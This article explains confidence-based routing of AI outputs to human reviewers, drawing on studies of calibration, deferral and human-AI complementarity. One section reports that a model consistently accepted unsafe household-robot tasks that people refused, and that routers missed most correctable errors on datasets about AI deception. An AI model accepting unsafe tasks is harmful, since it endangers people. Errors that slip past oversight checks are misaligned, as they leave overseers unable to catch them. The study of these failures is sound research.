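# Can human reviewers catch model errors when the model chooses what gets reviewed?

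## How does confidence-based review work?

Confidence-based review divides work between an AI model and people. The model processes every case, and the software gives each output a score estimating how likely it is to be right. Outputs with high scores take effect immediately, and people review the rest.

*From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026) describes Microsoft's Azure Content Understanding, a document reader that gives each field of a document its own confidence score so that teams can decide what to check first. Suppose an accounts department uses such software to pay supplier invoices from scans, and a clerk checks any amount that scores below 0.90. The software reads the amount due on one invoice as 1,480.00 and scores that reading 0.97, so the amount goes straight to the payment system. On the next invoice, a creased photocopy, it reads 310.00 and scores the reading 0.71. That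 amount waits for the clerk, who opens the scan, sees that the figure is 810.00 and corrects it.

The 0.97 and the 0.71 are confidence scores, and the 0.90 is the threshold. Outputs above the threshold are accepted outputs, which the department doesn't review, and coverage is their share of all outputs. Outputs at or below the threshold go into the review queue for a person to check. Handing a case to a person is called deferral, and the clerk may or may not see the model's answer. If the 1,480.00 had also been wrong, it would have been a confident error, which is a wrong output above the threshold, and no clerk would have looked at it.

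### Where the scores come from

The most direct source of a confidence score is a class probability. A model that sorts inputs into fixed categories computes a probability for each category, and the highest one serves as the score. A large language model writes text, but it also computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word). If the vendor exposes these probabilities, software can read the one for the token that names the answer. In 2026, vendors also began to offer decision models, which take a question with a list of possible answers and return a probability for each answer. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists versions from TypeSafe, Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI, and *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (Kim and Qardahji, 2026) describes Microsoft's.

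A cruder method is to prompt the model to state its confidence, usually from 0 to 100, along with its answer. This works with any language model, but the values cluster. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B classify a standard set of film-review sentences as positive or negative. The model gave only eight different confidence values over the whole set, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half the sentences. A threshold can separate only values that occur, so the user has few settings to choose from. Withholding 23.6% of the outputs left 97.9% accuracy on the rest, and reaching 98% meant moving to the next available threshold, which withheld 39.7%.

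Software can also ask the model the same question several times and use the share of runs that agree as the confidence score. Merdjanovska and colleagues used four runs, which allows at most four distinct scores and costs four times as much as a single answer.

The last common source of confidence scores is a separately trained estimator, often a small "probe" that reads the model's internal activations and has learned from past outputs which patterns go with mistakes. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), which compared methods across seven datasets, the probe was generally the best method for two of three models. However, methods that need access to a model's internals, as probes do, can't be used on closed commercial models. That rules out 16 of the 27 methods tested in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026). Studies also disagree about which methods are best. *Same Answer,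 Different Confidence* (2026) attributes part of this disagreement to how the studies measured, because the score that looks better can change with the measurement even when the answers stay the same.

### Calibration and discrimination

One quality of a confidence score is calibration, the agreement between score and accuracy. If a model scores 200 outputs at 0.80 and 160 of them are right, it is calibrated at that score; if only 120 are right, it is overconfident there. Researchers summarize calibration in one figure, the expected calibration error. They sort outputs into bins by score, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. Brom (2026) stresses in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration describes groups of outputs and gives no assurance about any single output.

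Discrimination is how well the scores rank right outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three right outputs have scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two wrong ones have 0.80 and 0.60, there are six pairs of a right and a wrong output. The right one scores higher in five of them (all but 0.70 against 0.80), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

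Routing depends on scores that rank errors below correct answers, and even perfectly calibrated scores may not do this. Suppose a document-reading model is right on 90% of invoices and scores every invoice 0.90. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but their AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold sends the clerk either all of the invoices or none. Suppose a second model is also right on 90% of invoices but scores its correct readings 0.60 and its incorrect ones 0.55. These scores are poorly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.57 would send the clerk every misread invoice and no others.

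Real systems show milder versions of the same split. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a test on specialist examination questions and case vignettes, Microsoft-Decision-1 separated right from wrong answers fairly well (AUROC 0.811) but was heavily overconfident (calibration error 0.331). Repairing the calibration afterwards does little for routing, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain formally in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Many of the usual repairs rescale the confidence scores without changing the order of the outputs, so at any given coverage the organisation accepts the same outputs as before. Temperature scaling, the most widely used repair, can reorder outputs slightly, with correspondingly small gains. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, tried it on a model that traces blood vessels in retinal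 images and found the AUROC unchanged to three decimals.

Calibration still matters when the threshold is a fixed number, because it determines how many answers are sent for review. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model in the same rheumatology test, had confidence scores that understated its accuracy. A threshold of 0.90 deferred 37 of its answers in Spanish and 45 in English, but only three of the Spanish answers and four of the English ones were wrong. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) also reports evidence from hospital data that withholding uncertain cases helped least for conditions with poor calibration on the rarer class.

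### Where to put the threshold

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the classic rule for deciding which outputs a person should review. Suppose a wrong output costs 1 unit and a review costs *c*. If an output has probability *p* of being right, accepting it costs 1 − *p* on average. Chow's rule sends the output to a person when *p* is at or below 1 − *c*, because review then costs no more than acceptance. If correcting a wrong payment costs £50 and a clerk's check costs £2, then *c* is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.96. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restated the rule as a cut-off set by the relative costs of error and review.

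Whether an output gets reviewed depends only on which side of the threshold its probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when *c* is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Review also has diminishing returns, because the outputs most likely to be wrong are sent to review first. At a threshold of 0.96, the next output in line has only a 4% chance of being wrong.

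Chow's rule is optimal if *p* is the true probability. Actual scores are estimates, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when they contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of output. In practice, many users set thresholds less carefully than this. Saha reports that people leave decision models at the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits the task.

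Selective prediction (or selective classification) does not require costs to be specified, which is often difficult. It describes a system by its coverage, the share of outputs accepted without review, and its risk, the error rate among those accepted outputs. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the scores distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. The risk–coverage curve plots this relationship, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats it as the full performance profile of such a system. An organisation can then cap the error rate and accept as many outputs as the cap allows, or set coverage by how many reviewers it has and take the lowest error rate available at that coverage.

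On the best possible curve, a model with 90% accuracy and a perfect ranking could accept 90% of its outputs with no errors. At 95% coverage it would have to accept some errors, and accuracy would be 0.90/0.95, about 94.7%. Maganti's retinal model came fairly close to this ideal. Handing over a quarter of the pixels cut the error rate on the rest from 6.40% to 1.31%. Language models judging their own work do worse. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searches a patient's record to settle a question, such as whether a kidney injury followed a CT scan, then returns a verdict and a stated confidence. The agents' AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 and had almost no correlation with their accuracy.

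If an organisation uses such a curve to pick the threshold whose measured accuracy just clears its target, it will tend to pick one that did well on the test sample partly by chance. Brom found that thresholds chosen this way missed the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations, even though the new cases were of the same kind as the old. A stricter procedure called Learn then Test, which accepts a threshold only after a statistical test on its error rate, met the promised accuracy in all 190. Chatrath and colleagues instead aimed five percentage points above the target, then tested the frozen threshold on cases they had held back. This margin raised the share of policies that passed from 46% to 95%.

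### Allowing for the reviewer

Learning to defer takes the reviewer's accuracy into account, which Chow's rule and selective prediction do not. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), the system hands over a case when the model's highest class probability is no higher than the probability that the expert is right about that case. Suppose the model's highest class probability is 0.85 for each of two invoices. One is handwritten, and clerks read handwriting correctly 95% of the time. The other is in a language the clerks barely know, and they read it correctly 70% of the time. A fixed threshold of 0.90 would send both invoices to a clerk, while learning to defer would send only the handwritten one.

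The training data must include people's past decisions alongside the true answers, and Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the routing rule together. They do this because a model with limited capacity, trained alone on everything, may end up mediocre everywhere, when it would be more useful specialising in the cases where the expert is weak. More recent work has extended the idea to several experts. In the standard form that *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds on, each expert has an error rate and a fee, and the router picks the option with the lowest expected total of error and fee. Maganti still argues for plain thresholds, because they fit any existing system without retraining and require no model of the human. Thresholds probably remain attractive for these reasons, but they leave the reviewer's accuracy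 as an unexamined assumption.

Whatever the routing rule, one piece of accounting holds:

final error rate = coverage × error rate of accepted outputs + (1 − coverage) × error rate after review

Suppose the document reader processes 1,000 invoices and misreads 100. The department accepts 800, of which 40, or 5%, are wrong. The other 200 go to the review queue, which contains the remaining 60 errors. The clerks correct 45 of these and miss 15. They also change five correct readings to wrong ones, so 20 of the 200 invoices, or 10%, are wrong after review. The final error rate across all 1,000 invoices is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%. The error rate after review can change with the threshold, because a smaller queue tends to hold harder cases. It may also depend on whether reviewers see, and follow, the model's answer.

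Chatrath and colleagues use the same identity, written in terms of success, and their study shows how much the result can depend on its last term. They assumed that review of the deferred audits would succeed 90% of the time, rather than having clinicians do the review. Under that assumption, no threshold could raise any system's reliability above 90%. For one agent, GLM-5.2, the chosen threshold deferred only 10.9% of cases, too few for the agent to pass the test at the 76% target even with perfect reviewers.

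The case for the scheme is still strong, because reviewers are few and expensive and can seldom check everything carefully. A clerk who checked 200 of the 1,000 invoices at random would find about 20 errors, whereas the 200 in the queue contain 60. The scheme still helps when the confidence scores are much weaker. When Chatrath and colleagues ran Anthropic's Sonnet 5, about 16% of verdicts were wrong in the half of the cases with the higher stated confidence, which implies about 39% in the other half. An hour spent reviewing the less confident half would therefore find more than twice as many errors as an hour spent on the other half. Better ranking also reduces the number of cases people need to review. Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on the audits, at 72.5% and 72.8%, but Sonnet 5 had the higher AUROC. At the 76% target, people needed to review 29.6% of cases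 with Sonnet 5 and 39.2% with GPT-5.4.

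## How many of a model's errors reach a reviewer?

In a Google DeepMind experiment on fact-checking, slightly under half of the model's errors were sent to reviewers. In other studies, the share has ranged from less than 5% to about 70%. It depends on the size of the review queue and on where the errors fall in the model's confidence ranking. A longer queue helps only if people do better than the model on the cases in it.

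### An error count for one experiment

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and an AI fact-checker judge the accuracy of sentences better together than either does alone. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated the majority label as correct.

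The AI fact-checker was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web for evidence and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, so with two possible verdicts the score was between 0.5 and 1.

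The reviewers were 475 people from Prolific, a website through which researchers hire participants. They had no special training in fact-checking and did not see the AI's verdict. They rated all 1,918 sentences, about 5.5 times each, so the researchers could calculate afterwards what any threshold would have produced. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%.

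At a threshold of 0.62, people review 280 sentences and the AI's verdict is used for the other 1,638. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the reviewers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Combining the two gave 89.3% accuracy over the whole set, 1.6 percentage points above the AI alone.

Jain and colleagues report percentages. The approximate counts below are calculations from those percentages and do not appear in the paper:

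- The AI is wrong on 12.3% of 1,918 sentences, which makes about 236 errors.
- It is wrong on 39.5% of the 280 sentences in the queue, which makes about 111 errors.
- The other 125 errors, or 53% of the total, are among the accepted outputs, where nobody sees them.
- The majority votes are wrong on 28.7% of the queue, which leaves about 80 errors after review.
- The final total is 125 + 80 = 205 errors, or 10.7% of all sentences, which agrees with the reported accuracy of 89.3%.

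The confidence scores helped direct errors to reviewers. The queue of 280 sentences contained about 111 of the AI's errors, while a random 280 would have contained about 34. But there were nearly six times as many accepted outputs as queued sentences, so although only 7.6% of the accepted outputs were wrong, they contained 125 errors, more than the queue did. Even if reviewers had corrected every error in the queue, those 125 would have remained, and 6.5% of all sentences would have been wrong.

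Review removed a net total of only 31 errors, partly because people also overturned correct verdicts. In a second round of the experiment, single raters working without help were right on 61.5% of the queued sentences that the AI had got wrong and 71.3% of those it had got right. At these rates, one person reviewing the whole queue would correct about 68 of the AI's 111 errors and overturn about 49 of its 169 correct verdicts. Majority voting gives a better net result but requires several ratings per sentence.

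Better reviewers can reduce only the errors in the queue. In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, the combined accuracy at the same threshold rose to 90.3%, or about 186 errors. The 125 errors that raters never saw came from the AI alone and did not change, so practice cut the errors left in the queue from about 80 to about 61. In an earlier round, showing raters the evidence that the AI had found took the combined accuracy to 91.3%, but this too could reduce only the errors in the queue.

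The 89.3% is probably a little too high. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because it did well on these same 1,918 sentences, and they list the lack of a separate tuning set as a limitation. Brom's tests showed how often thresholds chosen this way do worse on new cases. The AI is also old. A current model would make fewer errors on such sentences, but that alone wouldn't put a larger share of its errors in the queue, since the share depends on how well the scores rank the errors.

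### Routing on harder tasks

A larger study also led by Jain, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), had much less success with routing. It used 3,957 questions from eight datasets related to the oversight of AI. These included whether an AI assistant's message is deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which of several claims about a culture are true. The study recruited 416 raters from Prolific and took the most common answer among three of them as the human answer for each question. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

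Sonnet answered 65.3% of the questions correctly, and people working without AI help answered 62.5% correctly. Only the people were right on 12.7% of questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. An ideal router, which picks the right answer whenever Sonnet or the person has it, would therefore score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. Both were wrong on the remaining 22%, so no routing rule could have helped there.

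Shi and colleagues then tried to reach that ideal with real confidence scores. They combined four kinds of score with several ways of rescaling them, and paired each model with people who worked either alone or with AI assistance. Counting each dataset separately, this gave 260 configurations. For each one, they tried up to three routing rules and kept the one that did best on the test questions, which an organisation could not do in advance. Even so, the results were on average 0.3 percentage points below those from using only the model or only the people, whichever was more accurate on that dataset.

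That is a demanding comparison, because an organisation may not know beforehand which source is better for a given task. Across all 3,163 test questions, routing between Sonnet and unassisted people did score about 0.9 points higher than Sonnet's 67.0% alone. An ideal router would have scored about 12 points higher.

One of the three rules was an ordinary threshold on the model's confidence, fitted on separate training questions. With Gemini, it sent people only 54 of the 3,163 test questions. Gemini's accuracy of 64.9% implies about 1,110 errors, so even if all 54 were errors, fewer than 5% of Gemini's errors reached a person. People had the right answer to 418 of the questions that Gemini got wrong, and the rule sent them 15 of these. With Sonnet, the rule sent people just under 10% of the questions, or about 300, while Sonnet made about 1,040 errors.

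A threshold fitted for accuracy will probably end up this low whenever low confidence doesn't identify the cases that people handle better, because accepting nearly all of the model's answers is then the most accurate policy a threshold can produce. An organisation that adopted it would send almost nothing to its reviewers.

### How well the scores find the errors

Part of the difference between the two studies could lie in discrimination, or how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In the later study, the models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Two of the routing rules measured human confidence by how much the raters agreed, which had a lower AUROC of 0.64. These figures pool questions from several datasets, and Shi and colleagues warn that pooling can inflate an AUROC. A score that only separates an easy dataset from a hard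 one will look informative, even though it may do little to identify the wrong answers within either.

Jain and colleagues don't report an AUROC for their fact-checker. The counts at the 0.62 threshold imply an AUROC of at least about 0.68, if the scores rank no worse than chance on each side of the threshold. The true value may be much higher, but the published numbers don't show that the fact-checker's scores were far better than Sonnet's, so discrimination may not be the whole explanation.

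Recalibration did little to help. Shi and colleagues fitted corrections on training questions from all the datasets together. This lowered the calibration error on the pooled questions to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the error within single datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. A correction fitted to a mixture can balance overconfidence on one task against underconfidence on another and leave both in place. An organisation that uses a model for one kind of work will face the within-dataset error. Recalibration also didn't reliably improve how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

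Discrimination can also vary sharply between models on the same task. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) treated longer reasoning as a sign that a model was less sure of its answer. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B got 14 of 500 difficult mathematics questions wrong (2.8%). Deferring the 7.5% of questions with the longest reasoning cut the error rate on the rest to below 1%, so about ten or more of the 14 errors must have been among the 38 or so deferred questions.

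OpenAI's o3 got 19 questions (3.8%) wrong, and deferring its longest answers brought no improvement. A review queue of the same size would then contain only one or two of the 19 errors, about as many as a random sample would.

*System Switch* (2026) reports a similar result for fast models that hand some of their game decisions to a slower model. Two of the fast models were the most accurate of those used without extra training, but using their confidence to choose which decisions to hand over was no better than choosing at random.

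### How much there is to gain

Routing also depends on headroom, the gap in accuracy between an ideal router and either people or the model alone, whichever is more accurate. Shi and colleagues show that headroom equals the share of questions that only people get right or the share that only the model gets right, whichever is smaller. If people never succeed where the model fails, sending them questions can't raise accuracy, however good the confidence scores are.

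Their study left room for a gain of 12.7 points, so lack of headroom does not explain its poor results. They had chosen datasets on which models still made many mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) had less headroom, with people right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items. Routing there raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model's confidence was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers, so the scores were of little use for routing.

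A confidence threshold can use headroom only where it coincides with low confidence, and results for individual datasets suggest that this varies by task. One of the eight datasets in the Shi study consists of factual questions that call for a web search, which makes it the closest to the earlier fact-checking experiment. On its 240 test questions, Sonnet scored 81.2% and unassisted people scored 80.4%. Routing succeeded with Sonnet, as it had in the fact-checking experiment. The best rule reached 86.2%, gaining half of the ten points that an ideal router would have added. Gemini scored 89.2% on the same questions, and routing added at most 0.4 points.

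Shi and colleagues compared a router based on agreement between repeated answers with two versions of a router that uses a language model. The language model reads the question and decides who should answer it. On the three datasets about deception and unsafe actions by AI systems, about 59% of the errors that people could have corrected were missed by all three routers, compared with 3% to 4% on the other five datasets.

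In 39 household-robot cases, people correctly refused an unsafe task, while Sonnet accepted it in all five of its sampled answers. Because all five answers agreed, its agreement score was at the maximum and the router kept its answer. No threshold below that maximum would have sent these errors to a person. A safety team would presumably want people to review these cases.

### Cases that people also find hard

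Sending an error to a person helps only if the person does better than the model. People and models tend to struggle with the same cases, so the outputs the model is least confident about are also likely to be hard for the reviewer. Zellinger and Thomson call the resulting loss "accuracy drag". Their calculations leave out this loss because they assume a perfect human expert, as many studies of deferral do.

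In the Shi study, people and Sonnet often got the same questions wrong. People were right on about 76% of the questions that Sonnet got right but on only 36.7% of those it got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, people would have been right on 62.5% of both groups, and an ideal router would have scored about 87% instead of 78%.

But a second AI model would have been a poorer check. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. An ideal router could reach 78.1% to 79.1% on the test questions by pairing either model with people, and 74.9% by pairing the two models with each other. People were less accurate than Sonnet overall, but they corrected more of its errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. This supports human review even where the model is more accurate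 on average.

Sending a model's uncertain cases to people can still help when people also find those cases harder, provided that their accuracy falls more slowly than the model's. Konuk, Welch and colleagues tested this on ultrasound scans of ovarian tumours in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (MICCAI, a medical-imaging conference, 2024). They used scans from 3,652 patients, with laboratory diagnoses as the ground truth, and assessments by 66 doctors, about 14 for each examination. The doctors made more mistakes on the scans that the models were unsure about, but the models' error rate rose faster, so below a certain level of model confidence the doctors were more accurate. Referring the cases below that level to doctors gave better results than either doctors or models achieved alone.

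The fact-checking experiment shows the same pattern. As the AI's confidence fell, its accuracy dropped below the raters', which is why the 280 sentences were worth sending to them. In the Xu study, however, the AI was right on 37.7% of the items where it had low confidence, while unassisted people were right on 28.4%. Those items were difficult for the AI, but handing them over to unassisted people would have lowered accuracy on average.

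Even within one study, people can do better than the model on one task and worse on another. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. When people and Sonnet differed on such questions about cultures, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17. On reasoning puzzles, people were right 11 times and Sonnet 17. A single agreement threshold for both tasks would send people the puzzles, where they did worse than Sonnet, along with the culture questions, where they did better.

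In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 differed from the human consensus on 3 of the 79 cases that annotators felt sure about and 6 of the 21 that they marked as uncertain. This is weak evidence that model errors overlap with human uncertainty, because the sample is small and the consensus itself may be wrong on the uncertain cases.

Zellinger and Thomson recommend choosing experts by their error rate on the kind of question that the model defers. A reviewer's average accuracy is the wrong qualification. They suggest that some very able mathematicians would do worse than a model on routine problems, which bore them, and better on problems that need ingenuity. A screening test that included the routine problems would then reject the people most useful as reviewers.

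### Reviewer hours against unseen errors

Raising the threshold takes more of reviewers' time, and past some point it makes the final result worse. The table gives approximate figures for the fact-checking experiment. Jain and colleagues collected about 5.5 ratings per sentence, and their raters averaged 25.2 ratings an hour. The counts and hours are calculated from the published figures.

| Policy | Sentences reviewed | Rater hours | AI errors nobody sees | Errors in the final result |
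|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 236 | 236 |
| Threshold 0.62 | 280 | 61 | 125 | 205 |
| Threshold 0.74 | about 600 | about 130 | fewer than 125 | about 236 |
| Review everything | 1,918 | 419 | 0 | 372 |

The first 61 hours of review remove a net 31 errors, about one for every two hours. After roughly 70 more hours, the threshold reaches 0.74 and the combined accuracy falls back to that of the AI alone. By then, reviewers have seen more of the AI's errors but have introduced enough new ones to cancel the gain. If everything is reviewed, reviewers see every error, but the result is the worst in the table because these raters were less accurate than the AI over the whole set.

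Konuk and colleagues found the same kind of optimum with doctors, a "sweet spot" beyond which further referral did harm. Its position depended heavily on how they computed the confidence score. With one method, the system did best when it referred 40% of cases to doctors, and with another, temperature scaling, when it referred only 5%. Temperature scaling had looked unimpressive on the usual measures of calibration and discrimination, which don't account for what doctors do with the cases they receive.

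When a model's confidence scores rank its errors well, a reviewer who starts with the least confident answers sees many more errors per answer early in the review than later. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a model to read reports of medical trials and answer whether a treatment had significantly raised or lowered an outcome. It got about 89 of 1,218 test questions wrong. Sending the least confident 20% of answers to a reviewer would put 64 of those errors in a queue of 243, or about 26 per 100 answers, and leave 25 unseen. The most confident 35% contained no errors, so a reviewer could in principle see every error by checking the other 65%. The last 25 errors would be spread over another 548 answers, at fewer than five per 100.

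Even with this ranking, the gain depends on the reviewer. Li passed the first model's least confident answers to Gemma 4 31B, a larger Google model that was less accurate on this task (87.5% against 92.7%). Combined accuracy rose to 93.4% when Gemma took over 10% of the questions, but at 20% it fell to 91.7%, below the first model alone. The first model had made 64 errors on the 243 questions in the 20% group, and Gemma made about 76.

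## Why are models sometimes confident and wrong?

A model's answer and its confidence score usually come from the same training data and the same reading of the input. If the data contain a falsehood, or the model misreads a figure, the answer is wrong and nothing in the computation lowers the score. Other confident errors happen because the score measures something other than whether the answer is true, such as how predictable its wording is. Developers make the problem worse when they train and grade models in ways that reward guessing.

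### Where confident errors come from

Some confident errors are falsehoods that the model learned from its training data. Large collections of text contain many falsehoods, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that models trained to imitate such text may repeat them. Suppose most web pages about Einstein's schooldays repeat the myth that he failed mathematics. A model trained on those pages will give the myth a high probability for the same reason it gives one to Paris being the capital of France. Outdated facts have the same effect. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists wrong and outdated knowledge as cases where a model can be wrong while its uncertainty is low.

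A systematic gap in the training data produces "unknown unknowns", which are errors on a type of case that the data left out. The model has learned neither how to handle such cases nor that they differ from the rest. Suppose every invoice in a document-reading model's training set came from Europe and put the day before the month. Given an American invoice dated 03/04/2026, which means 4 March, the model returns 3 April. The date looks like those in the training set, so the score is high. The model will make the same error on any American invoice dated in the first twelve days of a month (unless the day and month are the same number). A smudged date, by contrast, is a known unknown, because the training data included smudges and the model gives them low scores. Changes in the inputs after training can create new gaps.

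A model can also misread the input. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 102 questions about images of charts and tables. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got three wrong and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 16 wrong, but their average stated confidence was 97.9 and 97.8 out of 100. Eleven of Gemini's errors came on the 34 simplest questions, which the other five models all answered correctly.

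Visual errors persist even in the strongest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text, probably because the model reasons from what it has already taken from the image and more reasoning doesn't recover a mug it missed. The Google team built the test from questions that at least one model had failed, so its error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The test also measured correctness and consistency, not confidence. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

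The last cause is that token probabilities, when used as confidence scores, measure how predictable the next words are, which depends on phrasing as well as facts. A model that would consistently answer that a payment is late may split its probability between "late", "overdue" and "past due", giving a correct answer a low score. It may also complete a stock phrase with the wrong name and give that a high score. Wang and colleagues compared a score based on wording with one that samples ten answers and groups them by meaning. Averaged over four sets of questions, the wording score had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.66 on three models, and the meaning score between 0.75 and 0.77. For one model on biomedical questions, the wording score did slightly worse than chance (0.47). The models date from 2023, but vendors still offer token probabilities as a source of confidence scores.

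### Wavering errors and stable errors

A score based on repeated sampling avoids the problem of wording, but it measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is true. Suppose the document reader misreads 810.00 as 310.00 in 40% of runs. The chance that five runs all give 310.00 is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so disagreement nearly always exposes the error. If the reader makes the same mistake in 98% of runs, all five agree on 310.00 about 90% of the time, and the wrong reading gets the highest possible score. Even with twenty runs, all would agree on 310.00 about two-thirds of the time.

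Kalai and colleagues give an example of an error that changes between attempts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, so an agreement score would have been one in three. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The right answer is 1, but the model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as separate letters. Because its wrong answers took only two values, there was much less disagreement to detect.

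Many of the errors that strong models make on easy tasks appear in some attempts but not others. The five best models in Humanity's First Exam answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated runs and four variants of each task.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured how many errors a simple check for disagreement can catch. They put 4,326 short factual questions to four models. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and gave no final answer if they weren't. The table shows results as shares of all questions, with the error rates calculated from the published scores.

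| Model | Wrong without the check | Wrong with the check | Right without the check | Right with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

The check removed about two thirds of three other models' errors but only a third of Claude's. Claude had declined to answer about a third of the questions before any check, so its remaining errors were probably the more confident ones. About 37% of its answers that passed the check were wrong.

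Tests of two small open models support the same conclusion. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that the models had got wrong and asked them again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. For 62% of the errors, at least one version produced the right answer. No version did for another 36%, which suggests that the models lacked the knowledge or could not retrieve it. Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed errors in the two groups at about the same rate (36% and 34%). A model that lacks a fact may well invent a different answer each time, as DeepSeek did with the birthday, so its answers can vary even when they are always wrong.

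When one of the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", most of the persistent errors became admissions of uncertainty, and only 4% of the errors were still persistent and confident. The detectors missed half of those, although results varied widely between methods. The invitation is therefore an easy way to expose many errors, but the few confident ones that remain are harder to find.

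In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) measured the downside of letting a model decline to answer. Okutomi tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on 532 yes/no factual questions in 11 subject areas under three different instructions. A wrong answer counted as a confident error if the model put its chance of being right at about 80% or more. Coverage is the share of questions the model answered.

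| Instruction | Coverage | Right answers, share of all questions | Confident errors, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 100% | 63.9% | 21.1% |
| May decline if the question is too vague | 42.7% | 31.8% | 2.8% |
| Must check its own answer, may decline | 57.1% | 38.5% | 6.4% |

When the model had to answer every question, more than half of its errors were confident. Letting it decline cut confident errors from about 112 to 15. That drop was much steeper than the drop in coverage, so the model was better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. But it also gave up about 170 correct answers, and a reviewer would have had to handle 305 of the 532 questions. The self-check kept more correct answers but left 34 confident errors.

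Okutomi then tested whether confident errors are fragile. If they were, a small disturbance should shift the model's internal state more when it is confidently wrong than when it is confidently right. Okutomi added slight noise to the questions' numerical representations in three open models and found no clear difference. This only weakly supports the idea that some confident errors are stable, because the labels "confidently right" and "confidently wrong" came from GPT-4.1 mini's answers, and the three models given the noise may have made different mistakes. The study also has one author, who made its small test set, and it relied on an older, small model, so its percentages aren't reliable estimates of the rates in current systems.

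The household-robot cases described earlier are more direct evidence from a recent model. In those cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answer every time.

### Why training and grading reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, offer a two-part explanation of why models state falsehoods instead of answering "I don't know." The first part concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Producing valid statements is at least as hard as distinguishing them from invalid ones. They prove that, apart from some correction terms, a model's rate of false statements is at least twice its error rate when classifying statements as valid or invalid. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model can't distinguish true statements from false ones unless it has seen the fact in training.

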